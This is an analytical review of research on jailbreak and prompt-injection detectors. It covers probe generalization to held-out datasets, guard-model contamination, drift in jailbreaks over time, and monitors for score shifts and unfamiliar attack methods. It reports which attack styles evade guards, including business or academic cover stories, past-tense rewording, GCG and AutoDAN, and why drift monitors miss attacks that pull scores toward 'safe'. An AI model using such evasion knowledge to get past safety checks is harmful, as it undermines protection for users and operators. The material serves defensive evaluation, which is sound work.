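A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with shuffled data but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. This means that when it compared a malicious example with a harmless one, it ranked 8.8% of pairs incorrectly, up from 0.4%, a 22-fold increase. On three other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

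Some of this drop may come from how Fomin pooled the results. The held-out AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The results for single datasets avoid that problem and also show large drops. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on them with and without data from the same source in training.

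| Dataset | Contents | Same source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Mixed jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Mixed jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Mixed injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
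| SafeGuard | Mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe flagged about 17% of ordinary Enron emails when it had not trained on any from that collection. A company using such a probe could therefore get many false alarms from new kinds of harmless traffic, as well as missing attacks.

A developer could hardly have predicted which datasets the probes would do poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was held out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. The same probe caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

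Holding out one dataset can still leave similar attacks in the training data, so Fomin also removed whole categories of prompt. With AdvBench and HarmBench both missing from training, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Removing all the jailbreak datasets, or all the hidden injections, lowered accuracy by only about one point more than holding out a single dataset. The probe seems to have learned little about jailbreaks or hidden injections from other datasets of nominally the same kind.

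### Looking for the shortcuts

To see what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each corresponds to one recognizable concept. For Llama, the list had 131,072 features, of which about 47 were active on an average token.

He trained a classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out. If a feature reflects something general about attacks, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing. Fomin measures this with a coefficient-retention score:

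r(j) = minimum over datasets i of w(j, without dataset i) / w(j, all datasets)

Here w(j) is the weight of feature j. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and keeps at least 1.8 in every round except one, where it drops to 0.06. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03, or 3%, because only the worst round counts. Fomin found a real feature with 3% retention, which lost nearly all its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was missing.

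He called a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 44% were on Gemma 3 27B. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

A low retention score doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. A feature that detects the dataset's formatting will also lose its weight, so the score doesn't distinguish the two.

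The shortcuts don't explain the fall in AUC either. When Fomin removed all 14 of them from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for the loss. He therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. A classifier he trained on the same features identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy, against about 6% by chance, but that only shows that the information is available.

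Before training the probe, he deleted the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. Detection of one set of email injections improved by 21.4 points, but detection of InjecAgent's injections fell by 34.4 points, and overall accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, which may be why the problem is hard to fix. This overlap makes sense if different datasets contain different attacks.

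Six other standard remedies did no better. Fomin tried training against a second classifier that guessed the dataset, three ways of giving underrepresented prompts more weight, balancing the two labels, and setting the shortcut features to zero. The best gained 0.7 points.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later recovered part of the loss with little extra compute. After the user's message, they added an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. On held-out datasets, this raised average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 for Qwen3.5 9B, which already did well. Asking the model to sort inputs into classes named A and B worked almost as well, so most of the gain seems to come from having the model classify the input, whatever the classes are called.

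Developers of commercial guards have begun to use these tests. *Gate AI* (2026) evaluates a detector on 16 public benchmarks with a single threshold, so that nobody can tune it to each benchmark. Its diagnostic checks include leave-one-dataset-out testing, but the main result comes from shuffled data. Even a good result on held-out datasets would only cover fixed prompts, and Fomin warns that a guard may pass such a test and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

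### Young's test of ten guard models

Few outsiders can retrain a finished guard model with a dataset left out, but they can write prompts it is unlikely to have seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this with ten public guard models. He tested each on 1,300 prompts from public collections, including 500 from Shen and colleagues' forum jailbreaks, and on 145 new prompts. Many of the new prompts disguised a request as academic research or corporate security testing.

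Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that some guards may have trained on the public test prompts (contamination) and argues that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalize.

Before accepting that reading, it helps to look at the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything therefore gets a high score on the public set and a low one on the new set, even if it is equally good at both. Multiplying the difference in mix by the difference between a guard's accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts gives the drop that would occur for this reason alone:

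expected drop = (500/1300 − 10/145) × (accuracy on harmless prompts − accuracy on harmful prompts)

The last column below applies this formula to the overall accuracies that Young reports for each guard.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
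| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The mix explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop but almost none of Qwen3Guard-8B's. LlamaGuard caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts overall, so its detection rate could not fall much. Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

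Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small drop makes it look better than it is. Across the whole test, it caught half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had the next smallest drop, also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. A guard that flags prompts freely can score well on this test because 93% of the prompts count as harmful. A guard that flagged everything would have scored higher than all ten models on the new prompts.

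### Was it contamination?

Contamination may explain the large drops for the three best guards, but the new prompts were also much less explicit. Across all ten guards, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench, a public set of blunt harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and 97% on the new prompts with a business disguise. A guard that had never seen either set might show a similar difference. Young wrote the new prompts to defeat guards, and he acknowledges that this may have favoured styles he expected to work.

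Guards also follow different policies. Some of Young's new prompts ask for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family, or ask which household chemicals people should never mix. He counted these among the attacks and boundary cases, and guards mostly let both groups through. A shop might well want its chatbot to refuse the refund, but none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories clearly covers such a request, so passing it is arguably correct under that policy. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but that doesn't show that the guards' developers used the same rules.

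A guard's policy can also raise its score on the public prompts. Of the 800 harmful ones, 700 came from jailbreak collections. Many forum jailbreaks mainly give the chatbot a role to play and make no particular harmful request, so a guard that checks only for dangerous content may reasonably let them through. Qwen3Guard has a separate category for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, which would help it on these prompts even without contamination.

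Qwen Team's own results show how much the choice of policy can matter. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some services would block and others allow. The team scored the same 8-billion-parameter guard on the same prompts under two policies. When it counted controversial prompts as unsafe, the guard's F1 score was 91.4% on the Aegis benchmark and 68.9% on the ToxicChat benchmark. When it counted them as safe, the scores were 76.0% and 82.8%.

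Young accepts that he cannot prove contamination, and that the drop could reflect distribution shift or a reliance on familiar styles. A more closely matched test could separate these explanations by using new prompts written in the old style and public prompts rewritten in the new one. Memorization would be the likelier cause if a guard failed on new prompts in a familiar style. If it failed only when the style changed, the cause would be what it had learned about wording. For a company choosing a guard, a failure on disguised requests matters whatever the cause.

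### Guards that generalize better

Attacks can be new in format as well as in wording. The same harmful act may appear as a user's request, a step in an AI agent's record of its actions, or a message between two agents. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UniGuard* that guards often fail when the format changes, even if the harm is familiar.

They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one in several formats, including a long conversation, an agent's record and an exchange among several agents. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on these versions. In addition to training on labels, they used contrastive learning, which makes the guard's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats and those of different cases less similar. They also penalized the guard for being more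 confident than its accuracy across formats justified.

They tested the resulting guard on three benchmarks that supplied no training data. ATBench contains long agent records in an unfamiliar layout. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, each case includes the policy the guard must apply, which avoids the policy mismatch in Young's test. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
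|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, before the new training | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| AgentDoG-4B, built for agent records | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, built for policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

UniGuard scored 45 points higher on average than the model it started from, while its F1 on ordinary prompts and replies fell by about a third of a point. The specialized guards did very well on the task they were built for but sometimes failed almost completely on another. The average gap between UniGuard's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 43 points to 8, which makes its scores more useful for deciding which cases to send to a human.

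Most of the gain came from the more varied training data. When Pham and colleagues removed both the contrastive learning and the confidence penalty, the guard still improved by 32 points on average. This is encouraging for anyone with a large store of old failures, because rewriting known cases in new formats takes much less effort than discovering new attacks.

The absolute scores are still modest. On a test where half the cases are harmful, a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 67%, so F1 alone doesn't show that a guard is usable. The training formats also included agent records, although ATBench's layout was new. Pham and colleagues say they tested new formats and policies, and do not claim robustness to new kinds of harm, new tools or new ways for groups of agents to fail.

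Much better held-out results exist for narrow tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family, with no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, which gives the detector a stable pattern to learn. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from a single pool, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on unfamiliar traffic.

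A broader jailbreak detector from November 2026 did less well. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* reports twelve tests in which a detector adapted to one dataset was tested on another. On average, the new method had a lower false positive rate than a standard classifier (33% versus 47%) but a higher false negative rate (26% versus 17%). Average accuracy was only 1.6 points higher, so the method mostly traded false positives for false negatives.

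### When the chatbot changes underneath the classifier

Updating a model can also make a probe fail on prompts it used to classify correctly. The probe was trained on the old model's activations, and the update changes them.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how updating a language model could affect classifiers that flag toxic online comments. Each classifier read an embedding, a vector that the language model produces to represent a text, and had an AUC of about 85% to 90%. To simulate the update, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings without changing the classifiers. With noise of size 0.02, AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing.

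The classifier's confidence also gave little sign of the collapse. Its average fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. A company that monitored only the average could miss the problem. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers should retrain such classifiers at every model update.

The noise was far larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as about 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of roughly one degree. But according to their formula, they added noise of size 0.02 separately to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total length of the noise is then:

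0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The embedding has length 1, so the noise is about 60% of its length and turns it by about 31 degrees. A classifier's failure after a turn this large is much less surprising than a failure after a one-degree turn.

Random noise is also a poor model of an update. It moves each comment's embedding in a different direction, which destroys information, whereas a real update changes the model's parameters once and tends to move similar texts in similar ways. The researchers did try adding the same vector to every embedding. This should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking almost unchanged, so the near-chance AUC they report is hard to reconcile with their formula. They concede in an appendix that real updates may behave differently.

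The problem appears less severe in tests on real updates. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested fixed probes on models after fine-tuning or compression. Some probes lost accuracy, especially probes for private information after privacy training. Retraining the probes on the updated model's activations recovered most of the loss, which means that the model usually still encoded the information, but in a different way.

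How well a probe transfers to an updated model seems to depend on the update and on where the probe reads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes for harmful prompts from four base models, unchanged, to later versions, including chat and reasoning models. The probes transferred even though the internal representations had rotated. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied other properties of a text, such as its authorship, and found that probes transferred well at the positions of the text itself but less well where the model forms its answer. Many safety probes read the end of the prompt, close to that point.

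If an update shifts all of a probe's scores upwards, more harmless prompts can cross the old threshold while the AUC stays the same, because the ranking hasn't changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore tests the same prompts before and after an update with the threshold fixed. In the update from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate stayed within the study's twofold limit. Das and Fioretto had earlier found that probes lost accuracy at most layers in the same update, so accuracy and false alarms need separate checks.

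Researchers are also trying to make probes less dependent on one model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to move a probe from one model to another. After the target models received further refusal training, the transferred probes' AUC changed by only about one point, a smaller change than for probes trained directly on those models.

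Developers can repair this fault more easily than a gap in the data. The old prompts and labels remain valid, so developers can run the prompts through the updated model, save the new activations and refit the probe. A text-only guard doesn't need refitting, because it reads prompts with its own parameters. It may still meet unfamiliar text if it checks the chatbot's replies, as when models began to write out long reasoning. Qwen Team tested guards on reasoning and replies generated from prompts in BeaverTails, an existing benchmark. LlamaGuard4-12B's F1 score was lower than on the benchmark's ordinary replies (59.3% vs. 68.6%), but the older LlamaGuard3-8B's was higher (72.0% vs. 67.9%).

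## How fast jailbreaks change and detectors decay

A detector that misses unfamiliar attacks may still work well for a long time if such attacks are rare. How often developers have to retrain it depends on how quickly jailbreaks move away from those in its training data, and measuring that requires dated attacks. JailbreaksOverTime, by Piet and colleagues, provides a dated set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The exact rates are out of date because that year's chatbots are obsolete, but the experiments still help show when a detector can and can't keep itself up to date.

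### From website votes to daily attacks

Chatbot companies don't publish their users' prompts, so the researchers reconstructed what attackers might have typed on a given day. Their main source was JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. They kept only universal jailbreaks, which consist of an exploit (the reusable text that gets the model to comply) and a slot for any harmful request. The Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots of the site with its vote counts, from which the researchers collected 76 exploits.

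For each exploit, Piet and colleagues found the day on which it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). They treated that as the day it became known and ignored everything earlier. Between snapshots, they assumed that votes changed at a steady rate. They then drew ten jailbreaks for every day, imagining two equally common kinds of user. A novice picks an exploit that is already popular, while an experienced user picks one that is gaining votes:

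chance that a novice picks exploit i = v(i) / sum of v over all exploits

chance that an experienced user picks exploit i = growth of v(i) / sum of growth over all exploits

Here v is the net vote count, with negative values counted as zero. Suppose three exploits have 600, 300 and 100 votes and gained 0, 10 and 30 of them that day. A novice picks the third exploit 10% of the time, and an experienced user 75% of the time. It therefore makes up 42.5% of that day's expected sample despite having the fewest votes.

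This procedure produced 3,000 of the jailbreaks. Another 900 came from Shen and colleagues' forum collection of 2,674 distinct prompts. Piet and colleagues discarded most of that collection because many of the prompts were explicit role-play stories or had no exploit that could be reused with a different request. They added a harmful request to each exploit that lacked one, and used each request only once so that the detector could not succeed by memorising requests.

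The harmless prompts came from the same months of WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. WildChat also contains some attacks, so the researchers generated a reply to every prompt and read the 1,200 prompts that got toxic replies. They found 54 more jailbreaks among them.

### Nine months without retraining

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of labelled data and ran it unchanged on the other nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

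The rise in the miss rate is based on few prompts. The researchers averaged the rate over 28-day windows, which contain about 360 jailbreaks on average. A miss rate of 5.5% therefore means the detector missed about 20 jailbreaks in a window, and one or two popular exploits could account for that many.

The detector's confidence in the jailbreaks also declined, but slowly, as measured by the lowest score it gave to any jailbreak each day over the year. This suggested a remedy that requires no hand labeling after the first month. Each week, the detector labels all the new prompts. The developer then adds them to the training set as if every label were correct and trains a new detector on everything collected so far.

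| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The researchers ran each of these three experiments ten times. The detector without retraining had a margin of plus or minus two points, so its range at 1% false positives overlaps with those of the retrained detectors. The benefit of retraining is clearer at 0.1%, which is closer to what a busy service needs.

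A detector can learn from its own labels when jailbreaks change gradually. It doesn't have to be confident about a new jailbreak, as long as it puts it on the right side of the threshold. If this week's attacks resemble last week's, most of the labels are right, and training on them makes the detector more confident about the new wording. Next week's attacks then also differ only slightly from what it has trained on. The process fails after a large change, because the detector labels the new attacks harmless and then trains on those wrong labels.

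### When a detector's own labels mislead it

The method stopped working when Piet and colleagues gave it a weaker start or less data. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Without any retraining, the detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks whether it began with a week or a month of human labels.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining on its own labels | Jailbreaks caught |
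|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly, all prompts | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly, all prompts | 97.5% |
| One week | Monthly, all prompts | 96.7% |
| One week | Every two months, all prompts | 96.3% |
| One month | Weekly, most uncertain half | 97.8% |
| One month | Weekly, most uncertain tenth | 96.8% |

In every row but the first, the retrained detector did slightly worse than it would have without retraining. Most of these were single runs, and the differences are small compared with the two-point margin, so it is safer to conclude that retraining didn't help than that it did harm. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, however, weekly retraining after a one-week start raised detection from 95.5% to 97.3%, while retraining every two months left it at 95.5%.

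A detector that started with a full month of human labels caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the final month of data, whether it was retrained weekly or monthly.

Training on uncertain prompts failed, although developers often choose such examples when they pay people to label data, because a correct label teaches a model the most where it is least sure. When the model labels the data itself, it is also most likely to get those examples wrong, and the training set lacks the easy prompts that would have kept it stable.

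Label quality also limited two detectors that need less compute. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, caught 93.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 94.6% after retraining on its own labels and 99.7% after retraining on human labels. A detector that kept the Llama model frozen and trained only a small final layer caught 96.4% without retraining, 95.6% with its own labels and 99.9% with human labels.

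### Testing whether the exploit works

Piet and colleagues expected attackers to eventually use jailbreaks unlike any in the training set, so they built a second monitor that checks what a jailbreak does rather than what it looks like. A universal jailbreak should work with many different harmful requests, and the monitor tests whether it does.

The monitor examines a prompt only if OpenAI's moderation classifier flags the chatbot's reply as harmful. A language model then separates the suspected exploit from the request, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The monitor replaces the request with each of ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

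The kinds of harm have to differ because some prompts produce harmful text whatever request fills the slot. For example, a long, violent role-play story may lead the model to continue the story instead of answering the new request. All ten replies are then violent, but they count as only one kind of harm, so the monitor correctly classifies the prompt as not a universal jailbreak.

On the 2023 data, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught only 81.5% of all attempts because it doesn't examine those that failed. Its accuracy stayed the same across the ten months, while the fixed detector's declined. Some false alarms came from harmless text with words such as "wound" or "abuse", and others occurred because the test model sometimes answered harmful requests that had no jailbreak attached.

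The researchers then tried two automated attacks that are not in the dataset. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak text over many rounds. The table covers only the attacks that produced harmful replies, which were about three quarters of the total.

| Unseen attack | Caught by the retrained detector | Caught by the second monitor |
|---|---|---|
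| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The detector that had caught 99.7% of familiar jailbreaks missed about nine in ten of these. The monitor did far better but still missed half of the AutoDAN attacks, mainly because the model that separates the exploit from the request had trouble with prompts that were partly nonsense.

The monitor is better for finding jailbreaks than for blocking them, since it acts only after the chatbot has replied and needs up to ten more replies to decide. Of the jailbreaks that got past the retrained detector, 57% produced a harmful reply, and the monitor caught three quarters of those. When the researchers let it overrule the detector automatically, detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Analysts could also check what it finds and add the confirmed attacks to the detector's training set.

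### How much damage a new type can do

The miss-rate formula from the start shows why a detector with a nearly perfect record can deteriorate so suddenly. Take one that misses 0.3% of familiar jailbreaks and 90% of a new type, about what the retrained detector missed of AutoDAN. If the new type makes up 1% of attacks, the overall miss rate is:

0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1.2%

If it makes up 10%, the rate is:

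0.90 × 0.3% + 0.10 × 90% ≈ 9.3%

Once the new type makes up just under 6% of attacks, the overall miss rate reaches 5.5%, the same level the fixed detector reached after nine months of gradual drift. Each week, the detector would also label nine in ten of the new attacks as harmless and add them to its training set, so retraining on its own labels could entrench the error. With the second monitor also running, at most 49% of attacks like AutoDAN's would go unnoticed, and the overall miss rate would be at most 5.2% if the new type made up 10% of attacks.

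### Was the drift really slow?

Part of the slowness comes from how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They drew half of each day's JailbreakChat samples according to vote totals, which build up over months, so popular old exploits keep appearing long after newer ones emerge. The 3,000 samples also draw on just 74 of the 76 exploits, and each appears about 40 times on average with only the harmful request changed. A detector can easily recognise an exploit it has trained on. This repetition may be realistic for users who copy and paste, but it makes the dataset a poor test of how detectors handle people who reword what they copy. In Shen and colleagues' tests, rewording was enough to defeat one of OpenAI's safeguards.

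The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to get around it. It covers only single messages written by people, leaving out attacks spread over a long conversation and jailbreaks made for one particular request. Working jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves never appear on a voting site.

Ten months is also a short test for a method that learns from its own labels. In malware detection, where researchers have studied the same kind of drift for longer, *MADCAT* (2025) reports that a recent method for adapting detectors without new labels remained ineffective over about two years. That result may not hold for jailbreaks, which are a different kind of data, but it is a reason not to assume that ten months of success will continue.

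### What later records of real attacks add

Real conversations provide some evidence that jailbreaks change slowly. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six public collections containing 2.2 million conversations from 2024 and earlier. The collections included general chatbot logs and records of public hacking events. The researchers measured the complexity of users' messages in a dozen ways, such as vocabulary, readability and how far a program could compress the text.

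They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations using Cliff's delta:

delta = P(a random value from group A is higher than one from group B) − P(it is lower)

A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means they don't overlap. Across 36 comparisons, the average delta was 0.016. The largest, 0.20, was for length, with successful jailbreaks somewhat longer than ordinary messages. In WildChat, the only collection with dates spread over a long enough period, users' messages did not become more complex or more toxic over time. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that everyday users are not in an escalating arms race with developers.

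This result is weaker than it sounds because they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier rated both the user's text and the reply as toxic, whatever the user intended. By that definition, a crude joke answered in kind would count as a jailbreak, but a polite, well-disguised request for help with a weapon would not. The study may therefore have left out the kind of attack a developer most wants to know about.

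The wording of jailbreaks can also change while their complexity stays constant. Rewriting a request in the past tense was enough to get past GPT-4o, though it adds almost nothing to the request's length or difficulty. A detector trained on particular phrases can therefore decay while every measure in the study stays flat. Creo and colleagues infer that jailbreak complexity has a natural ceiling, partly because it didn't follow a power law, a distribution with many extreme values. The study doesn't prove this, because other distributions, such as the lognormal, also have no upper limit.

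More recent evidence also suggests continuity, though none of it measures change over time. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 jailbreaks and similar exploits from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested the collection once on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation, which includes the role-play prompts of 2023, worked significantly better than technical tricks.

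In January 2025, Google had seen hackers make only a "handful" of low-effort attempts to jailbreak Gemini with publicly known prompts, according to Computer Weekly. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) was describing simple cover stories that got past refusals, and iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reported that one attacker kept using a cover story after it had worked. When attackers reuse what works, there is more time to update a detector. But Google can report only the misuse it notices, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of generative models, so their habits from 2025 may not last.

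### Noticing drift without labels

If drift can speed up without warning, a developer needs some way to notice it before anyone has labelled the new prompts. One approach is to watch the guard's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, stored a guard's scores on a reference set of harmless prompts and compared them with its scores on the most recent 100 or 200 prompts. He used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

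D = maximum over all scores s of |share of recent scores up to s − share of reference scores up to s|

The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and recorded the highest D in each. He chose a value that only about 3% of those maxima exceeded.

He then built 800 test streams from four guards and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts, real jailbreaks and harmful prompts with optimised token strings. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor succeeded if it gave its first alarm after the change and gave none on a matching stream without the change. It succeeded in 694 streams, or 86.8%. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

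The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 changed streams. The 106 failures were false alarms, raised either before the change or on the matching stream. Detection speed depended on the combination of guard and attack. Using Llama Guard's scores, the monitor took about 94 prompts to detect a mixture of languages but only 28 to detect the token strings. With a smaller guard, DeBERTa, it was slower on the token strings than on any other change.

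### Why an alarm doesn't mean lower accuracy

Most of the changed prompts in Leong's streams were harmful, and the reference prompts were harmless. A guard that worked perfectly would score the two groups very differently, and that difference would trigger the monitor's alarm. Leong states that the 86.8% measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

Suppose a guard scores every harmless prompt below 0.1, and 30 of the last 100 prompts are jailbreaks. If the guard recognises all 30 and scores them above 0.9, D is about 0.30, just over the threshold of 0.292 that Leong used in one experiment. The monitor then raises an alarm, although the guard has made no mistakes. If the guard instead scores all 30 below 0.1, like the harmless prompts, D can be close to zero, and the monitor raises no alarm even though the guard has missed every attack.

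Both problems occurred in the experiments. One of the five changes was meant to hide harmful passages inside long, harmless texts, but Leong's program cut each text to its first 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful passage in 200 of the 300 examples, and the monitor still raised alarms because the harmless text around it had an unfamiliar style. The silent failure occurred when Leong streamed 22 attacks that had pushed DeBERTa's scores towards "safe", and the monitor on DeBERTa missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

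A second guard can help catch attacks like these. The two guards often gave very different scores to attacks that fooled DeBERTa but hadn't been optimised against the second guard. Checking for disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 such attacks, and using the best second guard flagged 46. This worked much less well against attackers who could optimise against both guards.

The monitor also works less well when attacks are rare. In a simulation with DeBERTa, paraphrased attacks had to make up at least 20% of prompts before the monitor detected them 80% of the time. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over a long period, could detect a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. Even 4% is much higher than the share Piet and colleagues found in WildChat, where 54 jailbreaks made up about 0.3% of the prompts they took from it, although their search would have missed any that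 drew harmless replies.

### When harmless prompts change

A change in what ordinary users ask for can set off a drift monitor, just as an attack can. Leong's monitor gave false alarms on 2% to 10% of unchanged streams, depending on the guard. When he mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including stories, code and long conversations, the rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. It was unclear how CUSUM behaves on such traffic, since one run gave false alarms almost all the time and another showed hardly any change.

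The guard's threshold has the same weakness. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that read a chatbot's internal activity. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, and then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One recent detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these across four chatbots. A developer could easily mistake these extra false alarms for a wave of jailbreaks.

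Resetting the thresholds on real traffic controlled false positives better, but it also showed that the detectors missed a large share of the attacks in certain families. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples. A developer can add examples of a missed family to this set, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing the set to catch more of one family could lower detection of others, so developers should test an updated detector on old attacks as well as new ones.

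### Looking for an unfamiliar attack method

A more specific alarm would go off when attackers start using a method the developer has never seen. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a stream of attack prompts. A switch between known methods should not set it off, because the developer has already prepared for both.

For each known method, the system stores how far a set of its prompts lie from the method's centre in the chatbot's internal representations. It then works out how unusual a new prompt x would be for that method:

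p = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far from the centre as x) / (number of stored prompts + 1)

If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far out as x, then p = 5/100 = 0.05. A low p is evidence that the prompt came from a different source. For each known method, the system averages −log p over the last ten prompts. The method with the lowest average fits those prompts best. If the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, no known method fits and the system raises an alarm.

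Qian and colleagues tested this with eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. Each stream contained 500 prompts from the new method. The system detected the new method in 46% of the streams, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole history detected it in 65%. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method, and switches between known methods triggered them less than 1% of the time.

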